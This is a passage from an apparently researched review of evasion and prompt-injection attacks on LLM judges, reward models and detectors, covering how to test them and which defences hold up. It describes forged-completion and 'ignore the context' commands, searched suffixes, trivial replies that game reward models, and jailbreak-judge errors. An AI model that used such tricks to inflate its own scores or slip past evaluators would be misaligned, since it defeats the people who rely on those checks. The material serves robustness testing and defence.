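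This pattern may be specific to Qwen. The two LLaMA3 judges differed little, with averages of 76.9% for the 8B model and 80.6% for the 70B model. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* tested different attacks and found that the 13B version of JudgeLM, a specialised judge, was more robust than the 7B version. A developer would do better to test a particular judge than to choose one by size.

### Fifteen attacks on the same judges

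Studies of a single attack are hard to compare because each uses its own judges and its own definition of success. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* introduces RobustJudge, a framework that runs 15 attacks under the same conditions. Eight insert fixed text or apply a simple change, such as repeating the answer 128 times. The other seven search for an effective change. For each task, a language model wrote a deliberately poor answer, which people checked. The framework then tested whether each attack could make a judge overrate that answer.

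On machine translation, the most successful attack was handwritten and combined several tricks, including a command to ignore earlier text and a pretence that the judge had already finished its task. Across four judges, it succeeded 94.55% of the time when they scored a single answer and 51.06% when they compared a poor answer with a good reference.

These two figures measure different things. In a comparison, an attack succeeds if the judge doesn't choose the reference, so an attack on a judge that chose at random would succeed 50% of the time. The measure also includes cases where the judge would have chosen wrongly without an attack.

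For scoring, an attack succeeds if

0.1 × (change in the judge's score) − (change in quality) > 0,

where the judge's score is out of 10 and a separate program measures quality from 0 to 1. For translation, that program is BLEURT, the metric to which Yan and colleagues' hotel review appealed so strongly. Any positive result counts, however small. An attack can even succeed without raising the score at all, if the inserted text lowers the quality measure and the judge's score stays the same. The 94.55% therefore shows that judges rarely lowered their scores enough to reflect the damage, but says little about how far the attack raised them.

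The search-based attacks mostly did worse than the handwritten ones. The searches that prepared a text on one model and transferred it to another, including the greedy search of Raina and colleagues, produced negative average gains on all four judges. Each search had a fixed budget, so an attacker with a larger one might do better.

How often the attacks worked depended heavily on the task. When the study averaged three attacks over four judges, judges comparing answers chose the poor one 74.0% of the time for summaries of computer code and 69.6% for summaries of news, but only about 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual questions. It's harder to say what makes a summary good than whether a sum is correct, which makes judges of summaries easier to mislead. Even so, the average for mathematics varied widely by judge, from 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

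When one judge had to choose the best of several answers, the attacks also succeeded less often with three candidates than with two. Adding more candidates usually made little further difference.

### The judge's own prompt

The wording of the judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* compared three widely used prompt templates on translation. The table shows how often judges failed to choose the reference when the other answer contained a fake completion, text suggesting that the judge has already given its verdict.

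| Judge | Vanilla template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% |

No template was safest for every judge. In this test, the Arena-Hard template fully protected Llama-3.1-8B but gave Mistral-7B almost no protection. It includes an instruction for the judge to write its own answer before evaluating the others, so this instruction doesn't reliably protect a judge either.

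A result for one judge with one prompt may therefore not apply to the same model in another company's system. An attacker who doesn't know the prompt is also less likely to predict the outcome, though Zheng and colleagues found that a search using reworded templates still produced replies that worked on the original template.

### Commands found by search

Many of these attacks use instructions, which makes them prompt injection as well as evasion. An attacker can write the instruction by hand or use a program to look for one. JudgeDeceiver, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, uses optimisation to search for text that, when inserted into an answer, makes the judge choose that answer over its rivals. The resulting text may not read like an ordinary command.

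*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measured instruction-based attacks on five judges, using four tasks that included translation and code review. The most effective attack, an adaptive search, succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. According to the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues, that maximum was against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, while a different attack reached 67.7% against the much larger Gemma-3-27B. Attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus succeeded less often, between 25.3% and 45.7% of the time. Attacks developed against one open model also worked on another in 50.5% to 62.6% of cases.

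### Judges tested in 2026

Forged authority has largely stopped working on some newer judges. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes a task in which a model decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and an attacking model tries to change the decision with invented evidence. In one successful attempt, the attacker put a forged update to a reviewer's score in the author's reply to the reviewers. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker, it succeeded 47 times out of 60 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, once against GPT-5.4 and never against itself.

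This resistance did not extend to a task where the model had to keep a piece of information secret. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 38 of 60 attempts, compared with 12 for Gemini. The task does not involve giving a verdict, but the result shows that one good result is little evidence of a model's general robustness.

Attacks still inflate scores, although the gains may be smaller. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8% of the time on average, by the lenient definition given above, but the average gain after adjusting for quality was equivalent to only about 1.2 points out of 10. GPT-5 was no improvement over GPT-4o on that measure, since GPT-4o had the smallest average gain of the ten judges compared.

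Plain commands also still work against some capable open models. A handwritten instruction to disregard the context succeeded 99.7% of the time on gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The average gain was equivalent to 8.6 points. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was not consistently harder to mislead than ordinary judges.

It is less clear whether trivial replies still mislead the newest models. The most recent judge that Zhao and colleagues tested was a May 2025 version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They nearly eliminated the errors by retraining a judge on empty openers labelled as wrong, but developers who prompt an ordinary model to act as a judge do not get that protection.

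Specialised training does not guarantee resistance to other attacks. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) compared general language models, security classifiers and a third design called Jev under identical conditions. One false statement caused one of the security classifiers to miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught, but made another more likely to flag emails. Jev completely resisted a set of forgeries on one task but let through 19% to 29% of phishing emails on another.

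Using several judges may help less than it seems. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of nine frontier judges whose errors overlapped so much that the nine together were worth about two independent votes. An attack that exploits a shared error could mislead a majority of such a panel.

A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be easy to sway. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between pairs of answers. The verdicts hardly changed when the researchers asked again neutrally, but 49% reversed when they argued for the other answer in a follow-up message. Appeals to expert authority worked better than reasons did.

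These reversals came more from uncertainty than from a tendency to adopt whichever answer was argued for. In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the first verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts but moved no more towards that answer than they did after a neutral question. Challenging a verdict isn't evasion in the strict sense, because the judged texts stay the same and the attacker needs a chance to reply. It could matter wherever people can appeal against an automatic mark by writing to the model that gave it.

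## How can evasion attacks be used to test a scorer's reliability?

Developers usually check a scorer by comparing its outputs with human labels on ordinary inputs. The result is an average, so an error that occurs on one input in a thousand hardly affects it. An attacker can search for inputs that cause such errors and submit only those.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a simple case. A language model gives one of three answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and a reward model scores each answer as

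r = 0.6q + 0.4s,

where q is the answer's true quality and s is a feature that earns reward without improving the answer. As an illustration, let the two common answers have qualities of 0.8 and 0.4, with s = 0, and let the rare one have a quality of 0.2, with s = 1. The rewards are then 0.48, 0.24 and 0.52. Over the answers the model normally gives, reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.9, and the reward model ranks 92% of pairs of different answers correctly. But the worst answer has the highest reward. Someone who generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward will get the worst answer 87% of the time.

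*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed collection of answers, whereas during training a reward model scores only what the current policy writes. If the policy's answers differ a lot from the benchmark's, the benchmark figure may be misleading. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026, not Lambert's textbook) concludes that a reward model has to be reliable in the regions that optimisation leads to, and that accuracy on held-out pairs cannot guarantee this.

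There is good evidence that the gap is large. *reWordBench* (2025) alters items from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in ways that preserve either their meaning or the correct ranking of the answers. Changing only the format of answers to math problems could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%, and many alterations lowered leading reward models' accuracy below chance. The reward model that preferred gibberish to GPT-5's answers had ranked first on RewardBench 2.

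A search for failures might find rare ones that even a large number of random tests would probably miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so this system would almost always look the same as one that never fails.

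### Running the test

The tester first writes down the threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can always succeed. For language-model judges, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* assumes the attacker is the author of a submission, who can put anything into their own answer but cannot edit the judge's prompt, alter data in transit or read a rival's answer.

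The threat model should normally assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues allow the owner to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by submitting queries. A company that relies on keeping its judge's prompt secret should therefore check whether the judge ever outputs it.

Next, the tester sets the attack budget, which limits how much of the input may change, such as the number of words an attacker may add to an essay, and how much effort the attacker may use. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting results against each limit separately. Even if two scorers both eventually fail on every input, one that takes ten times as many queries to mislead is harder to attack in practice. Query limits can be realistic because services restrict queries. Limits on the attacker's own computation are harder to justify,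 since few real attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

The tester then scores the unaltered items as a baseline and submits the same items under increasingly strong attacks. The tester starts with random changes of the permitted size, then tries fixed edits such as a stock phrase, attacks prepared on a surrogate, searches that use the scorer's own outputs and, if the tester has the parameters, searches that follow the gradient. The strongest test is usually an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defences in use.

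A many-step attack should do better than a single-step one, and an attack with full access should do better than one without. The success rate should never fall as the budget grows. If any of these checks fails, the stronger attack probably has a fault. Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more errors, and removing the budget limit. Without that limit, any working attack should eventually succeed on every input.

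A test that uses several attacks should combine their results item by item. Suppose two attacks each mislead a grader on 30 of 100 essays, and 10 of those essays are the same for both. An attacker who can try both attacks will succeed on 50 essays.

The tester also has to confirm that true quality did not rise. The most convincing way is to have people grade the original and altered items without knowing which is which. An exact check, such as running a program against tests, is just as good where one exists. The tester can also choose changes that cannot improve quality, as Zhao and colleagues did when they submitted a lone colon as the answer to a maths problem.

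Using a second learned scorer to measure quality takes less work, but that scorer needs its own validation. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* uses BLEURT for text and CodeBLEU, which measures similarity between programs, for code. On 200 outputs, BLEURT's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human ratings of correctness. CodeBLEU fell in 83% of cases where human auditors had confirmed that a program got worse, so it did not detect the damage in about one case in six. Where no reliable quality measure was available, the study treated quality as unchanged, so any real improvement in those cases would count as manipulation.

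The test items must also be actually bad. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten requests from a jailbreak study, all supposedly about forbidden political activities. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such items is weak evidence about the model's safety.

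Finally, the tester plots error against budget. The simplest method is to record, for each item, the smallest change found that misleads the scorer. If five bad essays need 3, 5, 5, 12 and 40 added words to pass, the error rate is 60% at a budget of 5 words and 80% at 12. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the equivalent curve for accuracy as

ρ(ε) = the share of items for which the smallest misleading change found is larger than ε.

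(On this definition, the tester leaves out items that the scorer misjudges before any change, or records their distance as zero.)

Testing at a single attack budget can give the wrong ranking because two models' curves may cross as the budget changes. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. When they used a budget other than the usual one for overall change across pixels, 17 of the 20 moved at least five places in the ranking.

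One proposal is to rank models by the area under the whole curve of accuracy against attack budget, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that is as robust on each item as the most robust model in the comparison. This avoids choosing a budget, but it gives weight to large changes that the scorer's owner may not care about, and the result depends on which models are compared. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) adds that the undivided area depends on accuracy before the attack, so it can't fairly compare models that start at different levels. The curve itself is more informative than either the divided or the undivided area.

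### What to measure

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion, such as getting a wrong answer accepted. The rate depends on which items it includes. Nassiri and colleagues attacked only rows that a model had classified correctly, so every success in their figures is a change of verdict. Other researchers use all items, which also counts errors the model would have made without an attack.

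For a scorer that outputs a number, the mean score gain is

(1/n) Σᵢ [s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ)],

where xᵢ is the original version of item i and xᵢ′ the altered one. If quality also changed, the tester can subtract the average change in quality, provided that both are on the same scale.

Change in rank is the number of places an item moves when the tester alters it and leaves the competing items unchanged. A small gain in score can produce a large change in rank, as it did in Raina and colleagues' experiments with Llama2-7B. Someone choosing a scorer for a competition needs to know the change in rank, but setting a pass mark requires knowing how many bad items cross it after being altered.

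Testers usually measure a detector's missed detections at a fixed false-alarm rate. They set the threshold on harmless inputs, for example so that a spam filter blocks 5 of 1,000 legitimate messages, and then measure what share of spam gets through at that threshold as the attack grows stronger. Biggio and colleagues tested PDF detectors this way. If the filters being compared had different false-alarm rates, the strictest one could look the most robust only because it blocked more of everything.

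### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses a language-model judge to decide whether exam answers are correct, and a tester collects 200 answers known to be wrong.

| What the tester submits | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong answers, unchanged | 8 of 200 | 4% |
| With random text added | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| With text found by an attack | 92 of 200 | 46% |

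People then review the 92 accepted answers and find that the added text has made 12 of them arguably correct. Accepting those 12 may have been correct, so the tester removes them from both the successes and the total. The corrected rate is 80 of 188, or 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 50%.

The attack did not cause all 80 errors. If they include all 8 answers that the judge accepted at the start, the attack changed 72 of the 180 verdicts that were originally correct, or 40%. Adding random text raised acceptance from 4% to 10%, which suggests that almost any addition has some effect, but most of the attack's increase came from the search.

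The reviewers looked only at accepted answers, which weakens the correction. The attack may also have repaired some of the 108 answers that the judge rejected. If it repaired the same proportion of those, about 14, the rate would be 80 of 174, or 46% again. A careful tester would have people review all 200 answers, as well as the ones with random text.

### When noise does as well as the attack

In their study of network-traffic classifiers, Nassiri and colleagues compared the evasion attack with random noise of the same size. They also submitted unchanged rows twice and got the same verdict every time, which rules out run-to-run variation in the models' verdicts.

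The attack's advantage over noise on TabICL almost disappeared at the largest budget on CIC-IDS2017, but on N-BaIoT it grew from 0.1 percentage points at the smallest budget to 51.4 at the largest. Whether TabICL is especially vulnerable to a targeted search therefore depends on the dataset.

The difference between the success rates of attacks and noise is not enough by itself to judge a scorer's reliability. It is close to zero when neither works, and also when both work almost every time. In the first case the scorer may be robust, while in the second it is so fragile that an attacker needs no skill. Reports should give both rates as well as the difference.

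The comparison should also give chance the same number of tries as the attack. If a random change succeeds only 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of K independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.99ᴷ,

which is 98% for K = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose this number because of a study in which one jailbreak method generated 392 responses per request, while its competitor's score came from a single response. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but they measured different things. An essay attack that uses 500 queries should likewise face a baseline of 500 random additions, with the tester keeping the best one for each essay.

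### Counting one decision 15,000 times

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared two detectors of malicious network traffic. One was XGBoost and the other was RoBERTa, a small language model that read each record as text. Their attack moves a malicious record x towards μ, the average harmless record:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ.

At ε = 0 the records are unchanged, and at ε = 1 every record has moved all the way to the average. The 15,000 malicious records are then identical, so each model's result at full strength is one decision repeated 15,000 times. XGBoost missed all of them and RoBERTa caught all of them, but this compares the models on only one distinct record. Atif and Ali noticed this by counting distinct records, and they drew no conclusions from that setting. Even at the weaker settings, there were only about 8,350 distinct records.

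A tester who adds one phrase to 1,000 essays has a large enough sample to measure how well that phrase works. But the phrase is only one result of the search that found it, so the sample provides little evidence of how well another run of the search would do. Measuring that requires repeating the search from different starting points.

Atif and Ali also kept 15,000 harmless records in each test. If they had used only malicious records, a detector that flags everything would have caught every attack and appeared perfectly robust. The table shows why this matters, using F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms where 1 is perfect.

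| Test | XGBoost: F1 | XGBoost: false alarms | RoBERTa: F1 | RoBERTa: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, same network | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.994 | 0.8% |
| Ordinary traffic, different network | 0.812 | 27.5% | 0.658 | 77.6% |
| Evasion, ε = 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.6% | 0.968 | 0.8% |
| Evasion, ε = 0.4 | 0.820 | 0.6% | 0.888 | 0.8% |
| Evasion, ε = 0.7 | 0.655 | 0.6% | 0.925 | 0.8% |

On the different network, both models caught 87% of the attacks, but RoBERTa did so by flagging most of the harmless traffic as well. Over-flagging doesn't explain its good results under evasion, where its false-alarm rate stayed below 1%. The models were almost tied on ordinary traffic from the same network, so the usual test would not have revealed either difference.

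XGBoost did better at ε = 0.4 than at 0.2, which fails the check that an attack's success should rise with its budget. An attacker who may move a record by up to 0.4 can stop at 0.2, so the fairest figure for each model is its worst result at any strength up to the limit. Up to ε = 0.7, this is 0.619 for XGBoost and 0.888 for RoBERTa, so their ranking doesn't change. But the attack never searches against either model, and one that did might make both results much worse. RoBERTa's results also come from a single training run.

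### Unreliable judges of success

When people cannot check each result, testers often use a language model to judge whether an attack worked. An error by that model then looks like a weakness or strength of the system under test.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If the true success rate is α, the rate that the judge reports is on average

T·α + F·(1 − α),

where T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. One system nevertheless appears to have a rate of 46% and the other 60%. This happens if T and F are 76% and 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. A tester who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the second system was less safe.

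*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that real judges may be much worse than this. The researchers attacked four language models to see whether they would produce harmful text, and had people label 6,642 of the outputs. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges that other researchers use to count successful attacks. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did little better than guessing. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four judges, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

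These judges probably do better on a typical set of outputs, because people labelled only outputs that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest cases to judge. The overall amount of overcounting is also unclear, because the paper's counts and percentages contradict each other on whether 22% or 78% of the labelled outputs were really harmful.

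A judge's errors can change how attacks rank against each other. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack (the share of judged successes that people confirmed).

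That correction removes false successes but does not restore the real ones that the judge missed. For the second system in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, precision is 75%, and multiplying gives 45% instead of the true 50%. Someone who knows both error rates can do better by solving the formula for α:

α = (reported rate − F) / (T − F) = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50.

This method requires human labels for a sample of both accepted and rejected cases, separately for each system and each attack. It also fails if T and F are nearly equal, because the judge's verdicts then contain almost no information. Adding more judges is not a reliable substitute for human labels. For several types of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. The paper suggests collecting several flagged outputs for each request before counting the request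 as a success, because a single flagged output may easily be a false alarm.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack shows that the scorer is wrong about that input, provided that someone has checked the input's actual quality, but a failed attack shows only that one search, with one budget, did not find an error. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them. For instance, flat gradients made neural PDF detectors look robust when they were not.

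Measured robustness is an upper limit on true robustness. If the smallest change found to mislead a scorer on an essay is 12 words, the true minimum is at most 12. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high result may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that a standard test with a fixed set of attacks can't distinguish them. They compared AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, with their own combinations. Even the version that needed the least computation matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models it had not been tuned on, across the full range of limits on overall change across pixels. AutoAttack had therefore missed some errors, although the improvement was usually only a few per cent.

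Robustness rankings can be wrong. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes that the result depends on the attack, which may not be independent of the model. A developer who trains a classifier to resist one attack, then tests it with the same attack, will probably overestimate its robustness.

An attack's failure is more informative if the same attack succeeds against a similar scorer that has no defences or that someone has deliberately weakened. If a varied set of attacks passes this check but fails against the real scorer, that is good evidence that errors within the budget are rare or hard to find. It isn't evidence about larger budgets or other kinds of change.

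A tester can sometimes determine with certainty whether any allowed attack would succeed. If the threat model allows only ten phrases, the tester can try them all. For some neural networks, researchers can also prove that no change below a certain size will alter the verdict. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but point out that each one applies only to particular inputs. A proof about 1,000 test images does not guarantee the same robustness for another image.

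### Worst case or average case?

Researchers disagree about whether these results should decide which scorer to use. A scorer is robust in the worst case on an input if no permitted change misleads it. Its probabilistic robustness is the probability that a permitted change, drawn at random from a stated distribution, does not mislead it. If only one added phrase in a million fools a scorer, it is not robust in the worst case, but its probabilistic robustness is almost perfect.

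*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, argues that the probabilistic measure is more relevant to real applications because it describes a model's overall behaviour around an input, not just whether one bad case exists. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) argues that training a model against the worst permitted changes can make it overly cautious and less accurate on ordinary inputs. It proposes requiring robustness to most changes instead of all of them.

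The main argument against the probabilistic measure is that an attacker does not choose changes at random. Carlini and colleagues add that worst-case tests are useful even without an attacker, because if a thorough search finds no error, unforeseen random variation of the same kind is unlikely to cause one. The probabilistic measure is also difficult to apply because somebody has to choose the distribution. Uniform noise on pixels or random words in an essay may look nothing like the variation a scorer encounters in use, and a different choice could change the result.

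Some researchers think that even the usual worst-case tests are too lenient. Those tests look for the worst change to each input but then average the results over all inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues that this average hides the inputs that are easiest to attack, just as early studies of membership inference underestimated the risk to unusual records by reporting average success. An auditor should look for the inputs that fail under the smallest changes. For a scorer, this matters more when attackers can choose what to submit, as spammers can, than when they have to answer a set question, as exam candidates do.

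Whether average or worst-case performance is the better guide to a scorer's reliability depends partly on who selects the inputs. Average performance on realistic inputs is the better guide if ordinary users send them without trying to raise their scores. Worst-case performance is better if people can search for errors and share what they find. Training a model against a reward model is also a search, so average accuracy is a poor guide there even though nobody intends an attack. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), which makes recommendations for the US Department of Defense, advises evaluators to report both measures, even when they think an attacker is unlikely.

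Having both figures allows the owner to work out when each scorer is the better choice. Suppose, for illustration, that grader A misjudges 1% of ordinary essays and 60% of attacked ones, while grader B misjudges 4% and 20%. If a share f of all essays are attacks, the two make equally many errors when

0.01(1 − f) + 0.60f = 0.04(1 − f) + 0.20f,

which gives f of about 7%. Below that, A makes fewer mistakes. This assumes that every mistake is equally serious, and an owner might care more about honest students who get the wrong mark than about cheats who get a good one. The share of attacks may also depend on the choice of grader, because students have more reason to cheat if they hear that a trick works 60% of the time.

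## Which defences hold up?

Developers usually try to fix a scorer once a test finds inputs that mislead it, but adaptive attacks have broken most published defences.

The longest record comes from image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016, and a year later they got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, as flat regions did by accident in the neural PDF detectors. Six of the seven failed completely and one partly. By 2020 developers were expected to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defences that had been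 tested this way. In 2025 a team with some of the same members attacked published defences for language models, and most of those failed too, including many whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks.

### Training on attacks

The two defences that survived in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model while training it. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

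min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Adversarial training finds the permitted change to each training example that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the model to do well on the changed example. Developers approximate this search with an attack such as PGD. If PGD takes seven steps, each training update needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

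Adversarial training also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, while accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%. Robustness also depends on the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained the same network against only a single-step attack, its accuracy under PGD was 0%.

One likely reason for the lost accuracy is that the model stops using patterns that are informative but easy to fake. An essay grader that ignores length is harder to fool with padding, but it loses some information, because good essays are often longer.

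For text, the inner search is slow and has to run again whenever the model changes, so developers often collect examples of an attack once, label them correctly and add them to the training data. Zhao and colleagues did this for judges that accept trivial replies such as "Thought process:". They took 20,000 questions from a set of 160,000 graded answers, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically announces what the solution will do without doing any of it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong answers and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on these and the original 160,000, producing judges called Master-RMs.

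| Judge | Trivial replies accepted, average | Worst reply and dataset | Agreement with humans (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Same model, original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B, with the 20,000 added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-32B, with the 20,000 added | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, cutting the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. This is surprising because the labels in the original data came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two-thirds of the trivial replies. The added sentences removed most of the remaining errors, and agreement with humans hardly changed.

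The protection generalises to some extent. The added data consisted of opening sentences and included none of the ten test replies, yet Master-RM-7B also rejects a lone comma and the Japanese word for "solution". But none of the ten replies contains an answer, so the near-zero rates are little evidence of how the model would handle a wrong answer with a persuasive argument, a planted command or a string found by searching against Master-RM itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest that later work should study phrases at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked it. The verifier that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned is a reason for caution, since it became more accurate on a fixed test set but then accepted gibberish during training.

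The token-by-token search of Pathmanathan and Huang, described earlier, uses the reward model to find its own failures, so the developer does not need to know in advance what they look like. Their method, REFORM, starts with the 5% of training pairs that the model ranks correctly by the widest margin, because earlier work suggests that these pairs influence training most. It writes new versions of both answers, keeps those that reverse the ranking, adds them to the data with the correct order, and retrains the model. On one dataset of 42,537 pairs, this added about 4,250, whereas a rival method needed 340,296 pairs in total.

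After retraining, accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could easily be chance. The retrained models were more robust on average to four kinds of edit (padding, repetition, misspelt harmful words and capitalised harmful words), though slightly worse on capitalisation in some cases.

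The four edits differed in kind from the answers that REFORM generates, so this is better evidence of generalisation than repeating the training attack would be. But the edits were fixed, whereas an attacker could run REFORM's own search against the retrained model. Pathmanathan and Huang say their method may be unable to generate every possible failure, and they do not claim that it makes reward models universally robust.

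### Filtering out suspicious text

A detector leaves the scorer alone and tries to stop adversarial inputs from reaching it. The usual method for text is to measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable. Raina and colleagues used the logarithm of perplexity,

−(1/n) log P(x),

where n is the number of tokens and P(x) is the probability that the language model Mistral-7B assigns to the text. They flagged texts above a threshold, and tested this on equal numbers of clean texts and texts with a universal phrase added. The best F1 scores ranged from roughly 0.70 to 0.82, depending on the phrase.

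These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags every text in a balanced test already scores 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). For one two-word phrase, the filter caught 98.8% of attacked summaries, but its precision of 53.9% implies that it also flagged about 84% of clean ones. In the best case, it caught 85% of attacked texts and flagged about 23% of clean ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 submissions were attacks, the filter would catch 85 of them and also flag about 2,300 clean ones.

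Fluent attacks get past a perplexity filter because perplexity measures how probable a text is, not whether it is true or good. "Let's solve this problem step by step" is a very probable sentence, and so is a well-written false claim that an expert approved the answer. A language model can write as many such texts as an attacker wants. An attacker searching for a phrase can also penalise high perplexity, much as Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled their attacks towards legitimate samples. Raina and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks may get round the filter.

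Another defence is to look for signs of an attack inside the scorer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* did this with sparse-feature classifiers, but it trained a separate one for each kind of alteration, and a real attacker could use a kind that none of them was trained on.

The same study's learned correction worked better on added phrases than on paraphrases, but it also changed up to about 15% of preferences that had been correct on unaltered pairs. The researchers also tried feature steering, which suppresses the features that attacks activate most. For one backdoored model, steering restored 95.1% of harmlessness preferences and the learned correction only 21.3%, so the better repair depends on the attack. However, steering lowered one model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83% to about 60%.

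### Eight defences for language-model judges

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* used its RobustJudge framework to compare eight defences on machine translation. Three try to detect attacks, using the perplexity of the whole text, the perplexity of short windows, or a second language model. The other five change what the judge reads. Re-tokenisation splits words into unusual pieces, which can disrupt a carefully chosen string. Delimiters mark where the submitted text begins and ends, a "sandwich" prompt repeats the task after that text, and an added instruction warns the judge about manipulation. The fifth, adapted from StruQ, keeps instructions and submitted text in separate fields and removes any reserved markers from the text.

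| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Ordinary function retained | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 27.7% | 43.3% | Two passes of a language model |
| Windowed perplexity | 21.7% | 40.0% | One pass per window, plus one |
| Language-model detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | One call per answer |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% | Almost none |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% | Almost none |
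| Sandwich prompt | 63.8% | 92.2% | Almost none |
| Added instruction | 61.8% | 93.0% | Almost none |
| Adapted StruQ | 59.8% | 84.1% | Almost none |

No defence was best on robustness, usefulness and cost together. The defences that stopped most attacks also did the most damage to ordinary judging, with both perplexity filters rejecting more than half of honest inputs. ("Ordinary function" means the share of honest inputs accepted for detectors, and how well the judge's usual scores were preserved for the others, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.)

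Three of the prompt changes did not help here, although they look easy to make. Attacks succeeded slightly more often with delimiters, a sandwich prompt or an added instruction than with no defence, when 59.7% succeeded.

The study also averages the first two measures, the attack success rate and the share of ordinary function lost. The language-model detector has the best average, at 30.3%. But a judge with no defence loses no ordinary function, so its average would be half its attack success rate of 59.7%, or 29.9%, which is slightly better than any of the eight defences. The equal weights are arbitrary, and an exam board that expects many attacks would put more weight on stopping them.

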